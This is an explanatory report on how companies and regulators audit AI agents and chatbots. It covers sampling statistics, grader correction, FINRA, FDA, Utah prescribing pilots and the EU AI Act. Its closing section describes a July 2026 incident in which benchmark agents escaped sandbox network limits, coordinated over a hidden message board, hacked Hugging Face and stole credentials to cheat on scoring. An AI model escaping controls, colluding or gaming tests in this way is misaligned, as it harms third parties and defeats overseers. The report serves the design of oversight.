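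### Why people must read unflagged runs

Many companies start by reading the runs that an automated check has flagged. This is sensible for dealing with individual incidents, but it can't show what the check misses.

Suppose a grader, meaning a language model that judges finished runs, flags 400 of 10,000 runs, or 4%. People then read 500 runs chosen at random without seeing the grader's verdicts, with these results:

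| | Grader flagged the run | Grader passed the run |
|---|---|---|
| Person found a failure | 17 | 12 |
| Person found no failure | 3 | 468 |

If people had read only the 400 flagged runs, they would have confirmed about 340 (85%) as failures and lowered the company's estimate of the failure rate from 4% to 3.4%. But the grader also passed 12 failures in the random sample of 480 unflagged runs, which suggests about 240 in all 9,600. The true rate is therefore closer to 5.8%, so reading only the flagged runs would have made the estimate less accurate while making the grader look quite reliable.

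Dhuri ran into this problem when scoring the messages of the four coding agents. Text patterns first marked messages that seemed to report something, such as a planted instruction. The first round of human scoring covered only those marks, so it left out anything the patterns had missed. Dhuri later searched for further candidates, read 70 more and confirmed 68. This search also used text patterns, so the confirmation rate doesn't show how many messages both searches missed.

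The largest AI companies also seem to rely heavily on flags. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), an Apollo Research report, collects the companies' own figures. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of internal agent activity a week, or one to two in every thousand. After automated filtering and summarising, people read about 50 of these, which is at most roughly one in a million of all transcripts. OpenAI's reporting implies that it escalated between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding runs for review.

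Reading these 50 transcripts may be a good way to catch serious incidents if the filters rank them well, but it sets no upper limit on the number of failures that the monitors miss. Reading 50 random transcripts would set only a loose limit, because even if all 50 were clean, the failure rate could still be as high as about 6%. If Anthropic read 3,000 random transcripts a week and all were clean, it could put the rate below about 0.1%. But at 50 million transcripts a week, that would still allow for up to about 50,000 failures.

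*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that companies sample both flagged and unflagged runs, and compare human verdicts with the monitor's at each level of risk. It also warns that a percentage doesn't define a review policy unless someone works out how many cases people will read. Reviewing 1% of runs means reading 3 transcripts a month at a company with 300 monthly runs, and 100,000 at one with 10 million.

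### How human labels correct an automated grader

People make fewer mistakes than a grader but can't read many runs. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses human verdicts on a random sample of runs to correct for the grader's systematic mistakes. The company has the grader judge every run and people judge only the sample. It then estimates the true failure rate by taking the grader's failure rate across all runs and adding the average difference between the human verdict and the grader's verdict in the sample.

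In the example, the steps are:

1. The grader flags 400 of 10,000 runs, so its failure rate is 4%.
2. In each of the 500 runs that people read, subtract the grader's verdict from the human one, counting a failure as 1 and a clean run as 0. The 12 misses give +1 each, the 3 false alarms give −1 each, and all other runs give 0.
3. The average difference is (12 − 3)/500, or 1.8%.
4. The corrected failure rate is 4% + 1.8% = 5.8%.

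*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) splits the margin of error into two parts. The grader's average contributes a variance of 0.04 × 0.96/10,000, or about 0.000004. The differences have a variance of 15/500 − 0.018², or about 0.0297, which divided by the 500 runs is about 0.000059. The square root of the total is 0.8%, and 1.96 times that is about 1.6 points. The 95% interval is roughly 4.2% to 7.4%, which excludes the grader's own figure of 4%.

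Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 500 runs that people read, so running the grader on another 90,000 runs would barely reduce it. But without the grader, people would have to read about 860 runs instead of 500 to estimate the rate as precisely. The human verdicts on those 500 runs alone would also give an estimate of 5.8% (29 in 500), but with a wider interval of roughly 3.8% to 7.8%.

The better a grader predicts human scores, the fewer runs a person must read. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives the example of a study that would need 200 human reviews without a grader. If the grader's scores predict 70% of the variation in human scores, and it has graded 2,000 items, 65 human reviews give the same precision. Grading more items cannot reduce the number below 60. A grader that predicts none of the variation does not reduce the number of reviews at all,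 and a company needs a pilot study to find out how well its grader predicts human scores.

Companies can also use the grader's verdicts to decide which runs people should read. Ameur and colleagues show that the most efficient plan samples runs at a higher rate when their outcome is harder to predict. In the example, a flagged run is a real failure 85% of the time, while an unflagged run is a failure 2.5% of the time. The outcome is less certain for a flagged run, so the plan makes it about 2.3 times as likely to be read. But there are so many more unflagged runs that they still make up about 456 of the 500 runs read, with only 44 flagged.

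That plan would reduce the margin only from about 1.6 points to 1.4. Kim also found small gains from dividing human reviews unequally. The saving was at most 12.9% when the grader was very good on some items and poor on others, and barely 2% when the difference was moderate. A company that only wants to know its failure rate can therefore use a plain random sample and lose very little. It still has to read flagged runs to deal with the incidents in them, but that work needs a separate budget.

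*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) sets a minimum of 15 human labels in its software for prediction-powered inference, because the method can do worse than ignoring the grader when labels are very scarce. For rare failures, 15 is far too few. In the example, the grader is wrong in 3% of runs, so 15 random runs would contain no grader errors 63% of the time. The method would then leave the biased figure of 4% uncorrected and report a misleadingly narrow interval. Even with no misses among 500 labels, by the rule of three the grader could still be missing failures in up to 0.6% of runs.

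### When an old sample stops being valid

Human labels are expensive, so companies are tempted to measure a grader's errors once and reuse the result. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) favours an older correction suited to such reuse. It uses the share of real failures that the grader catches and the share of clean runs that it wrongly flags. In the example, these are 17/29 (58.6%) and 3/471 (0.6%). The corrected rate is (4% − 0.6%)/(58.6% − 0.6%), which is again 5.8% when calculated from the unrounded figures.

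The two corrections give different results if the company reuses them the following month. Suppose the grader now flags 6% of runs and nobody reads a new sample. Prediction-powered inference adds last month's difference of 1.8 points and gives 7.8%, while the older correction gives 9.2%. Lee and colleagues show that the older correction remains right when the mix of good and bad runs changes, provided that the grader still catches the same share of failures. Chen and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference is more precise when the labelled runs are a random sample of the runs in question.

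Resolving the disagreement depends on whether a grader's error rates stay the same when the agent changes, and the evidence suggests they often don't. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of three graders that judged whether web agents had completed their tasks. The graders recognised 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of runs, but only 18% to 48% among the longest. If a new model takes longer routes to the same result, a correction based on the old model's shorter runs would make the new model look worse than it is.

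*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found that reusing one correction for different models can reverse a comparison. On biology questions, one grader was only slightly better than guessing on the first model's answers but clearly better on the second's. When the calculation assumed the same error rates for both, the corrected result ranked the less accurate model higher, with high confidence. In simulations by Ameur and colleagues, a single reused correction never put four agents in the right order in 250 attempts, while fresh random audits kept the average error for every agent below 0.3 points. These simulations are partly artificial, and the researchers have not yet run the full procedure on live agents and graders.

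The safest rule is to start a new sample whenever the model, its tools, its instructions or the grader changes in a way that could matter. This limits how much a company can learn about one version. If its staff read 60 runs a week and the model changes every four weeks, they read 240 runs of each version. Even if all 240 are clean, they can only put the failure rate below about 1.25% before starting again. Older results still help staff decide where to look, but they can't be used to estimate the current version's failure rate.

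### Runs that are not independent

The formulas treat runs as independent, but many runs share a task, a code repository or a faulty web page, so they tend to succeed or fail together. A reviewer therefore learns much less from a hundred runs on the same task than from one run on each of a hundred tasks.

Dividing the number of observations by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, gives the equivalent number of independent observations. Here m is the number of observations in each group, and ρ measures how similar observations in the same group are, from 0 to 1. In *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026), experts checked 3,487 steps from 313 runs, or about 11 steps per run, by agents that operate on-screen menus and buttons. Treating each run as a group, if ρ were 0.1, which is a guess, the design effect would be about 2, and the 3,487 steps would be equivalent to about 1,700 independent ones.

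Ignoring such groups can make equally good systems appear to differ. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good systems on 400 tasks from 40 code repositories. When they treated the tasks as independent, they wrongly found at least one system better than another in 18.8% of simulations. When they accounted for the grouping by repository, the figure fell to 3.5%.

Failures can also come in bursts. Vaid found that agents cheat more often after seeing a teammate cheat successfully, so one failure may lead to many more in the same week. If a supplier's website changes on Thursday and every agent that visits it makes the same mistake, a reviewer who reads 300 runs from Monday will miss those failures. Spreading the sample over time makes it more likely to include such a burst.

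A manager who checks the results every day and stops as soon as they look good enough is likely to stop during a lucky streak. In 200 simulations by Ameur and colleagues, ordinary 95% intervals recalculated after every run stayed correct throughout in only 53.5% of cases. The wider intervals they recommend, which allow for repeated checking, stayed correct in 99.5%. A simpler solution is to fix the number of runs in advance and draw no conclusions until all of them are finished.

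### When readers make mistakes or disagree

The calculations so far mostly assume that the reader's verdict is correct. When failures are rare, a reader's false alarms can outnumber them, as a classifier's can. If the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, a sample of 500 runs contains half a failure on average. A reader who wrongly marks 1% of clean runs as failures would add about five false alarms, making the estimated rate roughly ten times too high. A second person should therefore check every apparent failure, which takes little time because there are few of them.

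Missed failures are harder to correct because nobody knows which runs to reread. Mohl and colleagues report that their scanners found some flaws that would have been difficult or impossible for human reviewers to find unaided. Showing readers the scanner's output can help them catch such flaws, but it may also lead them to accept its mistakes and to read less carefully when it flags nothing. To measure how many failures the scanner misses, a company should have people record their own verdicts before they see the scanner's.

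The company can estimate what share of failures readers catch by planting transcripts with known failures, like the canaries in permission prompts. If readers catch 32 of 40 planted failures, their catch rate is about 80%, and the company can divide the failure rate they find in real transcripts by 0.8 to estimate the true rate. This works only if the planted failures are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

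Readers may also disagree about what counts as a failure. One may see an unrequested refund as a serious breach, while another sees it as good service. If a strict reader finds failures in 8% of runs and a lenient one in 4%, reading more runs will make both figures more precise without resolving the disagreement. The correction by Lee and colleagues assumes that people have already settled such disagreements. In *How GUI Agents Fail*, experts judged the steps independently, without seeing some information that might have influenced them, and another expert settled the disagreements. Mohl and colleagues wrote a scoring guide that distinguishes between possible violations, clear violations, and clear violations that affect the result, and their reviewers discussed ambiguous cases together. Companies that publish a failure rate should also publish their scoring guide, since a small change in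 the definition of failure can change the rate by more than the margin of error.

### Harm that happens before anyone reads the run

Reviewers read the sampled runs after the agent has acted. Like the managers in the Mack Institute's hospital example, they can only repair any damage, for instance by restoring a file from a backup.

The number of failures that happen before a person sees one depends on the share of runs that people read. If they read a random share f, an average of 1/f failures will have happened by the time they see the first. A company that reads 5% of its runs should expect about 20 failures by then, however rare failures are. If its agent does 1,000 runs a day and fails once in 1,000, this takes about 20 days. A company with 10 million runs can measure its failure rate well by reading a random 3,000 of them, but on average about 3,300 failures will have happened by the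 time it sees one.

If people read one in every million transcripts, chosen at random, a failure that the monitors always miss would happen about a million times before anyone read an example. People may find a failure much sooner if a monitor flags it.

Investigating a serious incident can also take much more effort than routine sampling. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes how METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, investigated an incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigators examined about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries. They spent six days on site instead of the planned two, and the AI-assisted analysis cost about $400,000 in computing charges.

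Reviewing a sample of runs is most useful for failures that a company can tolerate several times before fixing them, such as clumsy replies or small mistaken refunds. Actions that must not happen even once still need a permission limit or human approval beforehand.

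## What do regulators accept in place of prior approval?

An online shop can decide for itself how many of its agent's messages a person should read before customers see them. A US brokerage firm has less choice, because script review is a legal duty for many of its messages. The duty comes from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Its Rule 2210 divides written messages into three categories, which FINRA (2026) sets out in Regulatory Notice 26-14:

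- Retail communications go to more than 25 retail customers within 30 days. A registered principal, meaning a supervisor with the right qualifications, has to approve each one before the firm uses it.
- Correspondence goes to 25 or fewer retail customers within 30 days. The firm may set its own review procedures and need not read every message in advance.
- Institutional communications go only to institutional investors, and the firm again sets its own procedures.

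A retail communication doesn't need prior approval if it is a post in an interactive online forum, or if it neither recommends an investment nor promotes the firm's products or services. Messages in all three categories must be fair and balanced, and must not mislead.

### Why chatbots fit the rule badly

If a customer asks a broker's chatbot whether to move savings into a bond fund, the answer may need a principal's approval, depending on whether it recommends or promotes something and on how many other customers receive it. The firm can't know either before the chatbot writes the answer.

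An answer that the chatbot writes for a single customer looks like correspondence. But if it gives 26 customers the same answer within a month, the firm may have sent a retail communication that no principal approved. According to FINRA, a chatbot's messages can fall into any of the three categories, and the speed and volume of AI-generated messages make the rule even harder to apply.

### The July 2026 proposal

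On 9 July 2026, FINRA proposed to drop the general requirement for prior approval of retail communications. Each firm would instead write procedures stating which categories a principal must approve before use. A firm that doesn't review every retail communication beforehand would also have to train its staff in the procedures, document the training, and monitor whether staff follow them. It would have to keep evidence of this and show it to FINRA on request.

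When deciding what needs prior approval, a firm should consider at least eight factors:

- how complex the product is, and how well the firm knows it
- the qualifications of whoever prepared the message
- whether the message recommends or promotes something
- whether the product comes from an affiliate or another company
- whether the message seems tailored to a particular person or audience
- whether it includes performance figures, rankings or comparisons
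- the medium and how the firm distributes the message
- any record of past problems with similar messages

For AI-generated messages, a firm may also consider the qualifications of the people who test and supervise the AI tool. Some scrutiny would move from the message to the tool and its supervisors. A principal would still have to review research reports for retail customers before use.

A chatbot that discusses a customer's own investments looks risky on several of these factors, which points towards prior approval, but that is hard to combine with a live conversation. A cautious firm would probably restrict the chatbot instead, for example with a fixed rule that sends every question about what to buy to a human adviser, and review a sample of the remaining chats. The notice doesn't set a minimum number of messages to review or a maximum error rate, so firms could differ widely in how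 much they check.

### How well did prior approval work?

Firms must file certain retail communications with FINRA, whose staff check them against the rules. A principal has to approve each message before the firm files it, so the results give some idea of what gets past a qualified human reviewer. These are the figures for 2023 to 2025:

| Type of filing | Number | Share that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|
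| All filed after first use | 172,898 | 10% |
| All filed before first use | 4,501 | 24% |
| – from new firms in their first year | 1,295 | 69% |
| – with certain fund rankings or comparisons | 1,315 | 13% |

Some of these violations were only technical. The figures also don't show how often principals miss faulty drafts, because they leave out the ones principals stopped. Still, prior approval by a qualified person is a weaker safeguard than it sounds.

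Supporters of the proposal can argue from this that investors would lose little if principals read fewer messages in advance. But a firm that approves messages that break the rules may also be bad at judging which messages are risky, and new firms seem especially weak at this. FINRA would still require new firms to file widely distributed messages in advance for a year, but the year would start at a firm's first filing instead of when it becomes a member, as it does now. About 60% of the new firms that filed waited at least 91 business days after becoming members to do so.

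FINRA also wants to let firms publish fund rankings first and file them within 10 business days. It calls the 13% violation rate relatively low, partly because the rate for all material filed before use is 24%. That comparison is misleading because new firms account for more than four-fifths of the violations in the 24% figure. Other investment-company material, which firms already file after use, has a violation rate of just under 10%. FINRA's staff took an average of 15 business days to review such filings in 2025, so a misleading ranking could be public for about five weeks before anyone at FINRA objected. FINRA acknowledges in its notice that investors could act on false information in the meantime.

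Before the proposal, some commenters told FINRA that requiring a principal's approval doesn't fit with extensive use of AI to review messages. FINRA expects the change to save firms time, especially those that send many messages. It concedes that some messages may get less oversight, but expects no material loss of protection because the content standards stay the same and firms remain responsible for meeting them. The proposal's safety depends on whether firms' later monitoring would find the problems that principals now catch in advance, and the notice has no data on that.

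Comments closed on 11 September 2026. FINRA must file a final version with the SEC before it can adopt the change. Until a new rule takes effect, firms still need a principal's approval.

### Medical devices with unbounded outputs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices, including software, before companies can sell them. Its *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) describes the difficulty with generative AI devices, which can produce "unbounded outputs for a set of inputs" and rely on general-purpose models that change quickly. By then the FDA had authorised over 1,200 AI-enabled devices, but none for mental health.

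The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, met on 6 November 2025 to discuss a hypothetical prescription chatbot that gives therapy at home to adults with major depression. The committee members mainly asked for evidence about the chatbot's results. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records no proposal to approve every possible reply in advance, though Patricia Arean, a former division director at the National Institute of Mental Health, suggested reviewing transcripts or simulated conversations as part of oversight.

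Before release, they wanted trials that compare the chatbot with something better than a waiting list and exclude as few patients as possible. The trials should measure patients' symptoms, their daily functioning, and how often the chatbot misses a safety problem. Clinicians should supervise it closely at first and step back gradually. After release, the maker should watch for declining performance, excessive use, and a gradual spread into uses the FDA never authorised. Patients and clinicians should have a clear way to report harm.

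The members thought it much riskier to sell such a chatbot without a prescription. They would consider this only for people with mild depression who already had a diagnosis, and only with evidence as strong as for supervised use. They were even more worried about a chatbot that makes the diagnosis itself, and were strongly uncomfortable with any unsupervised use by children and adolescents.

Even a good trial may not show how much its results depended on supervision. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth told the committee about Therabot, a generative chatbot that improved symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders in a randomised trial. His team monitored every message in near real time and intervened when necessary, so the trial is much weaker evidence about the chatbot without supervision than with it. NEDA made a similar inference when it relied on a trial of the scripted Tessa after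 the software had changed.

For later changes, the FDA accepts a predetermined change control plan, in which the maker describes the changes it intends to make and how it will test them. The FDA reviews the plan once, and changes within it don't need a new application. This resembles change control for an RPA bot, except that the regulator approves a range of future versions instead of one exact version.

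Speakers at the meeting disagreed about whether anyone can supervise software that keeps changing. Diana Zuckerman, who leads a health research centre, thought such software was nearly impossible to evaluate, especially for an agency with limited resources. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen wanted makers to analyse, before the FDA authorises a device, how its performance might drift. Jacobson argued that developers should test continuously while the FDA audits their methods. FINRA's proposal would similarly have the firm check the messages and the regulator check the firm's procedures.

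The committee's advice doesn't bind the FDA, and the agency's briefing paper states that it is neither draft nor final guidance.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has gone further and set numerical limits on how quickly physicians may reduce their oversight. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax a state rule for one company for up to 12 months, with two possible extensions, if the agency that regulates the field agrees. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes two kinds of medical pilot. AI systems from Doctronic, Legion Health and August AI can only renew prescriptions that a clinician has already written. Nolla Health's system can diagnose acne and start a new treatment.

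Nolla's system can prescribe only low-risk creams and other treatments applied to the skin. It must refuse patients or refer them to a physician if they are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or if they have severe acne or a condition that makes the treatment unsafe. The office calls these rules "hard stops".

Human review loosens in three stages in Utah's pilot. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The office's own description differs somewhat. In the first stage, two physicians independently approve every prescription. To move on, the system must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and miss no hard stops "across hundreds of cases". In the last stage, physicians audit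 at least 10% of cases each month.

The sampling formulas give a rough idea of what each stage can detect. The table uses Bruce's patient numbers for the first two stages and the office's 10% for the third, and assumes one prescription per patient, 1,000 patients a month in the third stage, and physicians who notice every failure:

| Stage | Cases read | If all are clean, failure rate is probably below | Chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 failure |
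|---|---|---|---|
| Approval in advance | 100 | 3% | 10% |
| Review afterwards, including the first 100 | 500 | 0.6% | 39% |
| Monthly 10% sample | 100 a month | 3% for that month | 10% each month |

The first stage can therefore reveal common mistakes before they affect a patient. It also protects those 100 patients from any bad prescription that the physician recognises, however rare. But a failure that affects one patient in 1,000 would probably not appear until physicians had stopped approving prescriptions in advance. In the third stage, an average of about ten such failures would happen before a physician reviewed one.

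Legion Health's pilot has stricter thresholds. According to PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*, physicians review the first 250 renewals in advance and must agree with more than 98% of them. They review the next 1,000 afterwards and must agree with more than 99%, and then the company moves to random monthly checks. Physicians can therefore disagree with at most 4 renewals in the first group and 9 in the second. If they would disagree with 2% of the system's decisions in the long run, the system has a 44% chance of passing the first test but less than a 1% chance of passing the second.

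These thresholds are good at catching systems that often disagree with physicians, but they count a dangerous renewal the same as a minor difference of opinion. A system that made four dangerous renewals among the first 250 could still have an agreement rate of 98.4%. Utah has partly addressed this with other requirements. Nolla's system must not miss any hard stops, and reviewers in Doctronic's pilot also score each disagreement for risk.

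An agreement rate between physicians and an AI also means little unless readers know how often physicians agree with each other. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* therefore expects companies to publish quarterly figures on how often physicians disagree with the AI and how often they disagree with each other. If physicians disagree with an AI's acne prescriptions 5% of the time and with each other 4% of the time, the AI is about as consistent with them as another physician would be. If they disagree with each other only 1% of the time, the AI's 5% rate is a problem.

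The state has already corrected one weakness in its sampling. Doctronic could originally leave the first phase after 250 prescriptions in total. Since a pilot's list can include up to about 200 medications, it might have left with little more than one prescription for each. Under the revised agreement, each group of medications moves on only after 250 prescriptions within that group, and the office must still approve the move. This stratified selection prevents many easy renewals of a common drug in one group from counting as evidence about drugs in another.

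### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), whose physicians advise the state on licensing, asked the state on 20 April to suspend the Doctronic pilot. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter. The state refused. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), two officials replied that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care.

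That is a good answer for the first phase, but the board objected to renewals without enough clinical oversight, which concerns what happens afterwards. Sources also differ on the second phase. The state's letter requires a clinician to review prescriptions soon after the system issues them, whereas Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10% of cases. Clinicians who read every case within days could correct far more mistakes than those who read one in ten. The board has since set up a working group that meets regularly with the office.

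In the pilots that start new treatments, reports from patients are a second safeguard. A company has to report any severe adverse event within 24 hours, after which physicians go back to reviewing every prescription. This should work for harm that a patient notices, such as a bad skin reaction, but it works less well for a wrong diagnosis, because the patient may notice only that a cream isn't helping.

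Nolla's narrow limits probably do more for safety than the sampling. A 10% audit would be reckless for a system that could prescribe opioids, but is easier to defend for one that can only prescribe acne creams. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy likewise demands more evidence for uses where a mistake would do more harm or be harder to undo.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

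The European Union's AI Act mostly leaves open which outputs a person must approve. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. High-risk systems include software that ranks job applicants or assesses credit, and AI in many medical devices. The oversight has to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. As appropriate, the people who do it must be able to:

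- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when something is wrong
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely

Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 explicitly requires human confirmation only when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as a face on a street camera. Two qualified people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. For other high-risk uses, a company may be able to comply without anyone reading each output. The Article sets no sample size, maximum miss rate or limit on how many systems one person may oversee.

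Some of these requirements are hard to meet with agents. A recruiter can reverse the rejection of an application, which isn't possible with an email that has already been sent. A stop button is useful only if someone notices the problem during the run. Awareness of automation bias is probably not enough to keep people attentive after dozens of approvals.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for uses such as hiring and credit from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, it postponed them from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. A European version of Nolla's system would probably fall under the 2028 date. A brokerage chatbot might never fall under Article 14, because the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include investment advice.

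### Who answers for an output nobody read?

FINRA holds US brokerage firms responsible for their messages whether a person or an AI wrote them, and the proposal wouldn't change that. A firm that read fewer messages in advance would save time but remain just as responsible for the ones it didn't read.

In Utah, every prescription also goes out under the licence of a named physician, who approves it directly or through a protocol that physicians have set for the AI. In the last stage, the physician is therefore responsible for prescriptions that he or she has never seen. Someone who approves an RPA bot is in a similar position, but can read every step the bot will follow. The physician can read the protocol, the hard stops and a sample of cases, but these leave out most of the individual diagnoses.

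The company is responsible too. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), makes Nolla "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the system and forbids it to disclaim liability for harm in its terms of service. Companies in the pilots must also carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI, or insure themselves. The state may offer them capped penalties or time to correct violations, but this limits only the state's enforcement, and patients can still sue.

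The AI Act divides oversight duties between the provider, which has to make oversight possible, and the organisation that uses the system, which has to carry it out. The Act doesn't itself entitle an injured person to compensation, so they would need to rely on other law, such as the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for harm caused by a defect, without proof of negligence. The injured person still generally has to prove the defect, which may be difficult if the only evidence is one bad output that the system doesn't repeat.

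Responsibility was least clear at the FDA's meeting, where one committee member asked whether it would lie with developers, clinicians or patients. Jacobson thought that developers should bear most of it when a tool directly causes harm. Andrew Trister of the health technology company Verily pointed out that liability instead usually falls on whoever deploys the tool, because technology companies have no equivalent of the malpractice system. Abrams feared that companies would use FDA authorisation as a shield against claims. Cass and NEDA's dispute over who had authorised Tessa's generative feature is a good reason to settle such questions in a contract before release, as Utah does.

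Liability gives a company a reason to look for failures, but only if patients or customers can recognise the harm and connect it to the system. Trister suggested that insurers' methods for modelling risk could help. An insurer setting a premium for AI prescriptions needs to know how often they go wrong and how much each mistake costs. A few hundred reviewed cases can provide a usable estimate for common mistakes, but the insurer would largely have to guess for rare and very expensive ones.

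## Which failures escape both automated checks and sampled review?

Insurers can't price a failure that nobody has seen, and some failures are hard to detect with any of the methods that have replaced script review. Suppose an automated check misses 10% of harmful runs, and people then read a random 2% of the runs it passed and notice 80% of the failures in them. The share of harmful runs that go undetected falls only from 10% to 9.84%. Reading a sample is still worthwhile because it can reveal a weakness in the check, but only if the failure is common enough to appear in the sample and the reader can recognise it. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents caused serious harm in July 2026, and the case shows several ways this can go wrong.

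### The July 2026 incident

From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program using one specified security flaw. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the benchmark was scored.

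Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed, and they were looking for a way to cheat. OpenAI reports that 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board. During the attack, agents gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded four private code repositories. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

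Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. It announced the attack on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which attributes it to an autonomous AI agent system. The company did not yet know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its research computers. The following day OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. OpenAI announced its models' role on 21 July.

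Several forms of oversight were absent during the tests, and others failed:

| Form of oversight | What happened |
|---|---|
| Limits on network access | In place, but agents got past them through a shared internal service |
| Classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity work | OpenAI had switched them off to measure the models' full ability |
| Auto-review of tool calls | Not in use |
| Automated monitoring of agents' reasoning | Focused on internal coding work, not research runs |
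| Security alerts | Raised on 27 June and 5 July, but the tests continued or soon resumed |

People had also seen warning signs. In late May, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. After the alert on 27 June, responders found a message board that ExploitGym agents were using, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. After the alert on 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the shared service. They rebuilt it, fixed the flaws they knew about and resumed testing two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some signals and failed to act on others. No agent alerted a person, and METR found only three to six that considered it.

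METR's investigation did not cover the safeguards, so this account of them comes mainly from OpenAI. The incident is little evidence of how well Auto-review works, because it wasn't running. OpenAI later tried it on some of the transcripts and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. This is encouraging, but flagging actions in an old transcript is easier than stopping hundreds of agents that can keep trying.

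### Harm too rare to sample and too unusual to check

Suppose one run in 100 produces a clumsy email that costs $5 to fix, and one run in a million causes $10 million of damage. Averaged over all runs, the emails cost 5 cents per run and the disasters cost $10. A company that reads 3,000 random runs will get a good estimate of how often the clumsy emails occur, but has only a 0.3% chance of seeing a disaster.

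An automated check can examine every run, so a failure doesn't escape it just by being rare. But developers tune checks on the incidents they know about, as Anthropic did with auto mode. A check may catch a new kind of harm if the harm involves a familiar bad action, such as using a stranger's password, but is more likely to miss it otherwise.

In July, a single agent started the main message board. If there were 30,000 runs, someone who read 500 at random had a 1.7% chance of picking that agent's run. More than 50 agents were posting within a few hours, and the board eventually had 1,200 participants. That would be 4% of 30,000 runs, so a random sample of 100 would probably have included a few. But the first theft of Hugging Face's internal data came a little over two days after the first message, so a weekly sample would have been too late.

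Limits on access are the best protection against such failures because they work even if nobody recognises the danger. OpenAI's limits depended too much on one shared service. It has since added separate network controls around each sandbox and around the wider group of computers, so that one flaw shouldn't be enough to let an agent escape. Backups and other ways to reverse an action reduce the damage if the limits fail.

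Staff also need permission to stop a run when they see something they can't explain. Pausing the evaluation on 27 June would have delayed OpenAI, but the delay seems minor compared with what followed.

### Harm made of acceptable steps

If an agent issues 1,000 unnecessary refunds of $40, the company loses $40,000, but a rule that allows refunds of up to $50 will pass every one. A person who reads one of those runs sees only a small, generous refund.

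Several agents can produce the same effect together. In May, some of OpenAI's agents left notes in the shared service asking whether other agents had a file they needed. They used credentials that OpenAI had given them and exploited no flaw. A reviewer could reasonably have dismissed any one of those notes, but together they became a message board, which agents then used to share ways of reaching the internet.

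The July agents divided up their work. METR estimates that one coordinating agent sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 transcripts, 9 agents had received work that could be traced to the coordinator. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks, because the results would help the others. Someone who looked only at the outcome of such a run would see an ordinary failed task.

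The agents' discoveries also remained usable after their runs ended. On 19 July, in a separate test, agents built on a different model regained administrator access by using material that earlier agents had left behind. Sampled review examines each run separately, so it is poorly suited to catching harm that builds up over hundreds of runs.

Many of the later steps, including the use of stolen credentials, were plainly wrong on their own. The incident therefore supports the claim that each step will look innocent less strongly than the claim that agents can do more damage together.

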